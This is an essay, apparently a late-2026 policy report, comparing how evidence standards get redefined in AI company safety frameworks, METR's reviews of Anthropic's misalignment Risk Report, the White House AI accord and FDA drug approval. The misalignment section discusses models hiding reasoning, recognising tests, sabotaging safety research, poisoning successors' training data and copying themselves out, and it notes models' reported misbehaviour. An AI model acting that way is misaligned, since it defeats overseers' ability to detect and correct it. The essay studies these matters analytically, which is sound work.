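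In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, adds that a leading company can get others to raise their standards. He writes that when recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, rival companies become much more interested in it. If he is right, the careless rival in the example might improve instead. His argument also weakens the case for loosening commitments, because a company that makes its promises conditional on its rivals sets them a weaker example.

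Critics reply that a standard doesn't constrain a company that can lower it. A commitment matters most when it is hard to keep, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to decide that the old wording was mistaken. Anthropic's changes in May 2025 and May 2026 both came shortly before a major release and made the standard easier to meet. Defenders can answer that a company naturally rereads its rules when they are about to apply, and an outsider usually can't tell which explanation is true.

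The critics have the stronger argument, because the companies' defence supports changing a bad threshold but not letting the company alone decide that it is bad. Anthropic could publish a proposed change months before it takes effect, or apply it only to models it has not started training. Either would let the company correct mistakes while making it harder to fit the rule to its next product.

Anthropic accepts much of this. In its policy, it suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, and Amodei now proposes legislation with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of self-improvement. State laws already hold developers to the frameworks they publish. But Anthropic addresses California's legal requirements in a separate document, so violating the Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily violate California's law.

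### The five questions for the company frameworks

1. **Who can change the bar?** Anthropic's board can, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer and after consulting the Trust. OpenAI's leadership decides on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind also writes and revises its own text.
2. **By what act?** The company publishes a new version. It can also accept a weaker argument as "strong", or a higher risk as "sufficiently" minimised, without changing a word.
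3. **How fast?** Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind has issued four since May 2024. OpenAI's text dates from April 2025, and the revision it promised in August 2026 does not seem to have appeared.
4. **With what notice and reasons?** Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences. Its reasons range from several paragraphs to a single clause. It holds no public comment period.
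5. **Subject to what review?** Mostly internal. Boards can object, and Anthropic's Trust can block a decision that rests mainly on rivals' risks. Outside reviewers can criticise a decision but can't reverse it.

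## Outside review of a company's safety claim

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) as "low". Two months later, METR, a non-profit evaluator, gave its verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR thought the risk probably was low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Both judgements can be right because Anthropic and METR applied different standards.

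### Anthropic's case for "low"

Anthropic's Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In February, Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low". The report also covers an unreleased model, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

Anthropic defines misalignment as anything in a model's internal processing that could affect its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The definition excludes honest mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi objects that it also leaves out harm a model does incidentally while pursuing something else, and thezvi puts most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the hack of Hugging Face in that category.

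The argument sorts misalignment into known and unknown forms. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would show up across a broad range of situations and "context-dependent" if it appears only under narrow conditions. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic makes eight claims to show that the total is small:

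1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In tests, they were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising what they did.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic has seen models misbehave, but considers the behaviour unsystematic or a means to some goal at hand.
3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The evidence is experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, a look at how Anthropic trained the current models, and alignment tests.
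4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low. This relies mostly on past experience, and Anthropic is less confident of it than of Claim 3.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic argues that a model would have to think about its plan a lot, and so would get caught at least once.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment, partly because of Claim 1.
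7. The threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic worked through eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and a model copying itself out of the company.
8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Someone could try to plant it by tampering with training data, for example.

Anthropic also lists four limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they get bigger. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

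According to thezvi, the claims together imply that the risk is "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. The company doesn't always respond to uncertainty by rating its models as riskier.

The weakest point is how much the claims depend on one another. Anthropic concedes that if Claim 1 is false, many of the others fail too. Claim 6 has a similar problem, as thezvi points out. If there is a 2% chance of pervasive misalignment and safeguards would prevent 70% of the harm, the expected harm is 0.6% of a full catastrophe. But Anthropic would be unaware of the misalignment only if its tests had missed it, and a model that got past the tests would probably get past many of the safeguards too. If the safeguards prevent only 20% of the harm, the expected harm rises to 1.6%.

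The alignment tests have the same difficulty. Anthropic holds that models' awareness of being tested only partly undermines the results. That may be true of a typical model, but a dangerously misaligned one would have the most reason to behave well when it suspects a test. There is also a worry that Anthropic knows which tests it will run and could train towards them without meaning to. Claude raised this too, in a review of the argument that Anthropic printed in the report. (A model's opinion on whether models like it are trustworthy isn't worth much when it is favourable, but an unfavourable one deserves some attention.)

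### Why METR agreed with the rating but not the report

METR's best guess was that Anthropic had the rating right, but Jurkovic and colleagues credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk.

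There are good reasons to trust a model's limited capabilities more than its goals or the company's safeguards. A model that can't carry out a long campaign of sabotage is unlikely to succeed at one, whatever its goals. Evidence about those goals comes largely from tests the model may recognise, and evidence about safeguards depends on the company noticing when they fail. Anthropic's record of noticing such failures is mixed. It discovered last summer's intrusions into outside organisations only when it reviewed its records after the incident at OpenAI.

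The same evidence can support the rating and still be inadequate. Suppose that, before any testing, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that the tests catch 60% of such models and never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to about 4%, so the best guess is that the model is fine. But someone who wants the chance below 1% would have to call the evidence inadequate, and would need tests that catch at least 91% of dangerous models.

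Anthropic only needed a best guess to choose a rating. METR also asked whether the evidence would convince someone who started out doubtful, and concluded that it would not. A regulator that put the burden of proof on the developer would have to ask the same question, and if it accepted METR's answer, the developer would not have met that burden.

How long a low-risk rating lasts also depends on why the risk is low. Good alignment training might carry over to the next model, but limited capabilities won't last, and they are getting harder to demonstrate. In June, before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and the tasks were too easy to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. Based partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic, METR still judged that Mythos 5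 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR wanted more time and information to be confident.

### Two reviews of automated research

METR had already given a similar split verdict in the spring. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the report didn't adequately support it.

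Much of the problem was Anthropic's survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, questions that were too coarse, and poor framing. Even if 20 researchers all said that a model couldn't replace a colleague, up to about 15% of all researchers might still think it could, by the rule of 3. METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

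METR "would likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from outside the report, namely its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. The review had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

By August the evidence had become harder to interpret. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because models scored too well on its best tests for the tests to distinguish them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products. The company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as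 fast.

That last point mattered because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an early warning. On 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. The disagreement may come down to the burden of proof, meaning whether a company should declare the threshold met only once it believes so, or as soon as it can't rule it out. The same evidence can lead to different answers under these two rules. The second suits an early warning better because it triggers sooner. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November.

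### What METR could see and what it could publish

The October and November reviews came out under very different terms:

| | Review of 20 October | Reviews of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| **What METR saw** | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | A private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data |
| **Anthropic's stated rights** | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
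| **What Anthropic removed** | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

To Anthropic's credit, it did not use its October veto even though the review was unflattering, and METR changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments. But even an unused veto affects what readers can learn. If companies can block reviews, the public may see only those the companies find acceptable, and can't tell whether others exist.

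On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR staff received company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Ukrainian journalist Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that Anthropic gave up its veto. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

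Three weeks later, METR used the new access to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" behind them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. METR described Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information, which sounds much broader than the narrow categories announced in October.

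Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some force, because rivals who learned how it speeds up research might copy it, and a faster race could be dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. This problem is worse because the redacted evidence concerned whether the company had crossed a threshold in its own policy.

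Deeper access will probably keep producing this problem, because the most informative evidence about automated research is also the most valuable to competitors. The redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, mostly didn't matter to its conclusions. In November, METR knew much more about Anthropic, but readers had to take more on trust. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

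### How independent is METR?

If readers have to trust METR's judgement, they need some reason to think METR is independent. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In the polemical blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects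 the money was always meant for METR, but concedes he can't prove it.

He also doubts that METR is big enough, since it has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. He rejects Anthropic's comparison with the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, because Anthropic can end METR's access but a bank can't expel its examiners.

Some of these points are stronger than others. Any good evaluator needs free or cheap use of the models, and few experts in this field have no friends at the companies. The point about banks is much harder to answer. If Anthropic expelled METR, METR could publicise it, which would embarrass Anthropic, but METR has no legal right to stay.

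METR's published work is the best evidence in its defence. A reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have called the company's report "far from adequate" or told the public about the miscounted survey answer. Sceptics can reply that METR accepted the company's rating of the risk all three times. But an honest reviewer would also have done so if the risk was low, so the agreement alone proves little.

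Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can check their judgement. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR isn't lying, but not that it made the right call on every hard question. Publishing the evidence would also make an overly friendly evaluator easier to spot, whatever its social ties. This is a good answer to Gyges's point about those ties, but the November redactions made it much weaker six weeks later.

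Cotra also thinks talk of "verifying" companies' claims is premature. Researchers have not settled on methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and the companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, but by then the White House was about to endorse audits.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, xAI, agreed to an accord on AI safety. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan within a self-regulatory approach. The companies promised to monitor their models' risks, establish internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings and the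 response.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, follows up on these promises. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that it formally adopted its charter in October. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on some. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still calls the accord "nonbinding".

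*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. The commitments set no deadline for the auditor to finish. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

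Oddly, a company hires its auditor up to a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. This could be useful if the auditor points out gaps in the drafts. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later judge its own work, and one that agrees to the scope of the audit before the standards exist may miss whatever the company adds to them.

Calling the accord "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on the companies. After what happened to Anthropic's models in June, few would feel free to ignore a White House request. That gives the accord some strength, but only as long as the administration backs it, and a later one could let it lapse without repealing anything.

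### What would an auditor audit against?

In finance, an auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that somebody else wrote. The accord has no equivalent rules. The obvious standards to audit against are the company's published framework and the internal standards due in January, but the company writes both. An audit against either would resemble the compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

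Such an audit could easily miss METR's objection. If a framework required a report on misalignment every six months, with a stated rating and a list of limitations, Anthropic's August report would pass. But judging whether the evidence in it justifies the rating takes someone who understands how alignment tests go wrong.

But a routine compliance audit might have caught what The Next Web considers the most serious disclosure in the August report. Anthropic introduced filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on its contractors' 133 million conversations with the models. Anthropic had not noticed the gap. An auditor could have found it by comparing the list of promised safeguards with the systems where they are switched on, without any theory of misalignment. Companies therefore need both kinds of reviewer, but the accord lets them satisfy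 the promise with one.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with reviews of very different quality. Her example is a firm that helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, published methods and independent checks on the auditors' work.

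Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business. Fortune discloses this. Her description of the gap doesn't depend on her motives, but her remedy should be treated with more caution. Accreditation could favour established audit firms over small groups like METR, which know more about frontier models but may lack formal credentials. She acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither can assess everything.

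Someone also has to accredit the reviewers. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to register and inspect the auditors of listed companies, and barred those auditors from designing the financial systems they audit. The accord sets up nothing similar for AI. The accountancy profession is acting on its own initiative. Desai mentions that the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and AIUC jointly offer a combination of SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, and a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. This is more demanding than a one-off audit, but certifying AI agents wouldn't establish whether a frontier developer can control its most capable internal model.

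Someone would also need to make the results comparable. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. If another team can't repeat a test, a company that dislikes the result can hire another auditor and get a different result. An accreditor could reduce this by requiring companies to disclose when they change auditors and why.

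### The five questions for outside review

1. **Who can change the bar?** METR sets its own standard for a convincing argument, but Anthropic decides what to do about the verdict. Under the accord, each company writes its control standards and chooses its auditor. The White House and the companies can renegotiate the accord.
2. **By what act?** A company can change an evaluator's terms, narrow an audit's scope or hire someone else. The task force set its deadlines in a meeting, and the White House announced them on social media.
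3. **How fast?** Anthropic moved from a veto to employee-like access within one autumn, and could presumably reverse this just as quickly. The accord went nine weeks without any dates.
4. **With what notice and reasons?** METR publishes its reasons and can disclose that Anthropic made redactions, though not what they hid. None of the December commitments requires a company to publish its audit.
5. **Subject to what review?** Other experts can criticise METR's reasoning where they can see the evidence. Nobody inspects the auditors, and neither METR nor an auditor hired under the accord can stop a release.

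## Drug approval and the meaning of substantial evidence

Unlike outside reviewers of AI models, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a product off the market if the evidence for it is too weak. Congress has also defined by law what evidence a drug needs. Drug approval is therefore a good test of how well a law can protect a standard of evidence from being redefined for political reasons.

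### What the statute requires

Until 1962, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress also required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. That phrase usually means a fairly low standard in American administrative law, but Congress defined it more strictly for drugs. According to FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, the evidence must consist of "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The investigations must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug has the effect its maker claims.

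Under the regulation 21 CFR 314.126, such a study should have a control group, a fair way of selecting patients and assigning them to treatments, measures against bias, a reliable way of measuring the response, and a sound analysis. These features help separate the drug's effect from other possible causes of improvement. For example, patients sometimes recover without treatment, and a doctor who knows which patients got the drug may see the result he hopes for.

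The applicant bears the burden of proof. As the Supreme Court explained in *Weinberger v. Hynson* (1973), the FDA must refuse or withdraw approval if substantial evidence is lacking. Inconclusive evidence therefore keeps a drug off the market. However, the definition of substantial evidence covers only effectiveness. The FDA must also decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the statute does not define that standard as precisely.

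### The arithmetic of two trials

The statute uses the plural "investigations", and for decades the FDA generally read this as requiring at least two. A trial usually counts as a success if a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of doing so well. A useless drug therefore has up to a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial, and up to a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials.

How many useless drugs reach patients also depends on how many of the candidates work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. One trial passes 90 of the working drugs and about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so about 20% of the drugs that pass are useless. If half the candidates work, the problem is much smaller:

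| Candidates that work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |

In the first example, requiring a second trial also means rejecting nine more of the 100 drugs that work, and patients wait longer for the other 81. A second trial protects only against chance errors. If both trials compare the new drug with an outdated treatment, both can succeed and still mislead doctors.

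### How one trial became the default

In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" if the agency decides, based on relevant science, that this is enough. The confirmatory evidence might come from a trial in a related disease, from similar drugs, or from laboratory work on how the drug acts. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that from 2017 approvals most often rested on one study.

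In February 2026, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, made one trial the default for drug approval. In the medical journal article announcing the change, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argue that two trials made sense when companies tested substances without knowing much about how they worked. Researchers now understand far more about mechanisms, and a second trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. The FDA would still ask for a second trial if a drug's mechanism was vague or the first trial had a weakness.

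In terms of the table, Prasad and Makary argue that drug development has moved from the first row towards the second. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how far it has moved. The change also depends heavily on the quality of the confirmatory evidence. A working drug is 36 times as likely as a useless one to pass a second trial (0.9 ÷ 0.025). If the confirmatory evidence is instead a change in a blood marker that 90% of working drugs and 30% of useless ones produce, a working drug is only three times as likely to produce it. If 10% of candidates work, about 8% of the drugs that pass one trial and change the marker would be useless, compared with 0.7% of those that pass two trials.

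The FDA turned the policy into draft guidance in June and deleted a statement that the law generally requires at least two trials. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that confirmatory evidence must be strong enough to replace what a second trial would have added. The usual 0.025 significance threshold may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work, and the FDA may accept a weaker result where other evidence is strong. The law firm thinks the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, though the company would still have to prove that its drug works.

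This change is due partly to better biology and partly to a different view of the harm that wrong decisions cause. In its notice of the draft, the FDA wrote that "somewhat greater uncertainty" may be justified in some critical settings because rejecting or delaying an effective drug also does harm. Rudner described this kind of value judgement. Neither the article nor the notice cites a comparison of outcomes for drugs approved on one trial and drugs approved on two, so the new default is at least partly a political redefinition of substantial evidence.

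### Seven safeguards

Several procedures are supposed to stop officials from weakening the standard, or at least make it obvious when they do:

- **The statutory definition** prevents the FDA from accepting testimonials or laboratory data alone as substantial evidence. Only Congress can change it.
- **Notice and comment** means that the FDA must publish a proposed change to a regulation and consider the public's objections. It must normally invite comments on major guidance too.
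- **Advisory committees** of outside experts discuss applications in public and often vote on them. GAO, the audit office of Congress, says they provide independent expertise. The FDA can overrule them.
- **Published reviews** explain why the FDA approved a drug. For new active ingredients, the law requires a summary that records disagreements within the review team.
- **Internal dispute procedures** let FDA scientists appeal against their superiors. In 2016 a senior official contested the approval of eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy. He lost, but the documents became public.
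- **The right to a hearing** lets a company contest a refusal or withdrawal before the FDA makes it final.
- **Court review** lets the company ask judges to overturn the result.

Hearings work better when the standard is precise. In *Hynson*, the Supreme Court allowed the FDA to deny a hearing to a company whose studies clearly failed to meet the regulation. But the Court warned that the agency can't do this if the regulation is too imprecise to tell whether the studies meet it, according to OpenJurist's *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*. Hearings can be very slow. In vLex's *Warner-Lambert Co. v. Heckler*, a judge found that several manufacturers had not proved their drugs effective, but the commissioner did not withdraw approval until four years later.

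Hearings and court review mainly protect companies from evidence standards that are too strict. When the FDA approves a drug too easily, the manufacturer has no reason to complain, and other people often lack standing, the legal right to sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it lacked standing.

### Aducanumab

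In March 2019 Biogen stopped two identical trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. With later data included, patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22% less than those on placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit. If each trial has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, a drug that doesn't work has about a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to work in at least one of two trials (1 − 0.975²). Stopping the trials early also made the results harder to interpret.

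In November 2020 the FDA asked an advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021, through accelerated approval. This allows the agency to rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, while the company runs another trial. The FDA used the amount of amyloid plaque in the brain as the surrogate, although the committee had never voted on whether plaque was a good enough one.

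FDA officials argued that patients had a fatal disease and no treatment that slowed it, and that aducanumab clearly removed plaque in both trials. Critics replied that earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed to help patients. Three committee members resigned. (Two later drugs that clear plaque did modestly slow decline, so the officials' bet looks better now than it did then. But they didn't have that evidence in 2021.)

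The statutory definition didn't prevent the approval, because Congress had also created the accelerated route. The committee and the published reviews did expose the weakness of the evidence and the disagreement of the FDA's own statisticians. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* describes the episode as a struggle between careful evaluation and pressure from industry and desperate patients.

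The most effective check came from outside the FDA. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials. Few patients could afford it without that coverage, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Congress also gave the FDA clearer power to require that a follow-up trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

### Policy by journal article

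The one-trial default was one of several policies that the FDA announced in medical journals. In May 2025 Prasad and Makary wrote that the agency would no longer routinely approve COVID-19 vaccines for healthy people under 65 without large new trials. They argued that the benefit of repeated doses for people at low risk was uncertain. In December another article called for randomised trials of CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's modified immune cells to attack cancer. Both changes required more evidence, so announcing policies informally didn't always favour industry.

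The FDA probably broke its own rules, however. *FDA's Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* (Oyster, Weinman and Bushman, 2026) points out that an FDA regulation forbids the agency from using such articles to announce new expectations to a broad audience for the first time. The agency should have published draft guidance and invited comments. But the law gives companies no direct right to sue over this, and a general procedural claim would face serious obstacles.

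Companies also have reasons not to take the FDA to court. Kathryn Edwards, a former head of the agency's vaccine panel, says in an Associated Press report that a manufacturer that fights the agency risks a worse reception for its next product (News4JAX, *FDA's new playbook*, 2026). Some companies also benefited from the new policies. The right to sue is therefore a weak safeguard, because everyone who has it depends on the agency's goodwill.

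The FDA cut back its advisory committees over the same period. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then its head of drugs, called meetings on individual drugs "redundant" and burdensome, and said the agency wanted to stop holding them. Another official called the committees slow and costly and said members "do not do their homework", according to the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. Makary limited the role of industry employees on committees to reduce conflicts of interest. At a separate agency, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines, also citing conflicts.

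Conflicts of interest are a reasonable concern, but holding fewer meetings is a poor remedy. Tidmarsh argued that the FDA could provide similar transparency by publishing its rejection letters. These letters can explain why the FDA refused a drug, but they come after the decision and don't let outside experts question anyone. *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that former commissioner Robert Califf found Tidmarsh's reasoning "hard to follow". The agency has also held "expert panels", which two researchers say may violate the law on advisory committees, according to Craven's summary in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (2026).

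McKenzie (2026), in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, reports that the FDA went against three of seven committee votes in 2025, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. The increase may be due to chance, since three or more disagreements in seven votes would happen about 9% of the time even at the old rate. In one of the three cases, the FDA was stricter than the committee, rejecting a product after a favourable vote. The drop to seven meetings is stronger evidence of a change.

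### What reversed the changes, and what didn't

Staff objections had little visible effect. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Richard Pazdur, a longtime head of cancer drugs at the FDA, said the one-trial policy and the way officials announced it had contributed to his departure. In the same report, Califf called the factors behind the policy reasonable and said over half of approvals already relied on one trial. His main worry was that a short article couldn't cover all the necessary details. Peter Pitts, another former FDA official, asked whether Prasad and Makary had consulted anyone.

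Congressional oversight worked better, with help from a change of leadership. Prasad left in April 2026 and Makary resigned in May. Representative Diana DeGette, a Democrat, had asked the agency whether its journal articles were official policy. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, replied that the CAR-T article was not official policy, nor were an article on treatments for very rare diseases and a document about fast reviews for favoured drugs (Al-Faruque (2026), in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026) notes that he replied in an unreleased letter, so companies again had to learn the rules indirectly.

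The one-trial default was not among the policies he disavowed. By then it had gone through the proper channel, though the public could not comment until four months after the announcement. Taking comments after announcing a policy makes the policy easier to defend, but makes the comments less likely to change it.

Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) warns that informal policies are easier to reverse and less likely to survive in court. This limits the damage a bad policy can do, but it does little to help a company that has to plan trials years ahead. More reversals may follow because the FDA has changed leaders again. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December and that Sara Brenner is the next acting commissioner.

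The committees may be recovering too, since the FDA began a nationwide search for new members in September (FDA, 2026). But more meetings won't necessarily mean stricter standards. In July a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they are safe or helpful (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Kennedy's supporters favour wider use.

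### What AI regulators could borrow

The most useful idea is to define in law what kind of study counts and put the details in a regulation. Anthropic's recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" would be too vague as a legal standard, because an agency would struggle to reject a weak argument quickly and a court would have little to check. A law could instead require a comparison group, a method chosen in advance, and disclosure of every relevant test. It could also put the burden of proof on the developer and require the agency to publish its staff's disagreements.

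Repeating tests could also help. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a good red team's test, it has only a 1% chance of passing tests by two independent teams. As with drug trials, this works only if the teams don't share a weakness, such as relying on the same list of known jailbreaks.

Other parts of the drug system fit AI badly. A drug company sells the same pill it tested and needs the FDA's approval for major changes, but AI developers can change a model, its filters or its tools within weeks. By the time the results of the laboratory trial with novices appeared, developers had released more capable models. A law would have to specify which changes require new evidence.

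Drug trials can also measure outcomes patients care about, such as survival. AI testers have to rely on surrogate endpoints, such as scores on practice hacking tasks. These raise the same problem as amyloid plaque, because a score may not reflect how dangerous the model is.

The worst harms from AI would be rare, while substantial evidence concerns a drug's benefit, which should appear in many patients. Drug regulators have trouble with rare harms too. By the rule of 3, a trial of 3,000 patients with no case of a particular side effect shows only that its rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Regulators rely on monitoring after approval to find rarer side effects, and can then withdraw the drug. This approach is much worse for AI when a single failure could kill thousands of people, or when anyone can keep a copy of the model after it is withdrawn.

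### The five questions for drug approval

1. **Who can change the bar?** Congress controls the statutory definition. The FDA controls the regulation and the guidance, and decides whether each drug meets the standard. The president and the health secretary choose the agency's leaders.
2. **By what act?** Changing the definition takes a law, and changing the regulation takes notice and comment. Officials can also read the same words more leniently, either in guidance or for a single drug.
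3. **How fast?** Congress added the one-trial option 35 years after it wrote the definition. Prasad and Makary changed the default with one article, and the draft guidance followed four months later.
4. **With what notice and reasons?** The FDA should invite comments before it makes a major change, but in 2025 and 2026 it often announced the change first. It published reasons each time, which let critics see how much rested on new evidence.
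5. **Subject to what review?** Companies can get a hearing and go to court over a refusal. Hardly anyone can challenge a lenient approval, so the main checks on a lower bar are committees, published reviews, Congress, and insurers that refuse to pay.

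## Air-pollution and radiation rules when governments redefine the evidence

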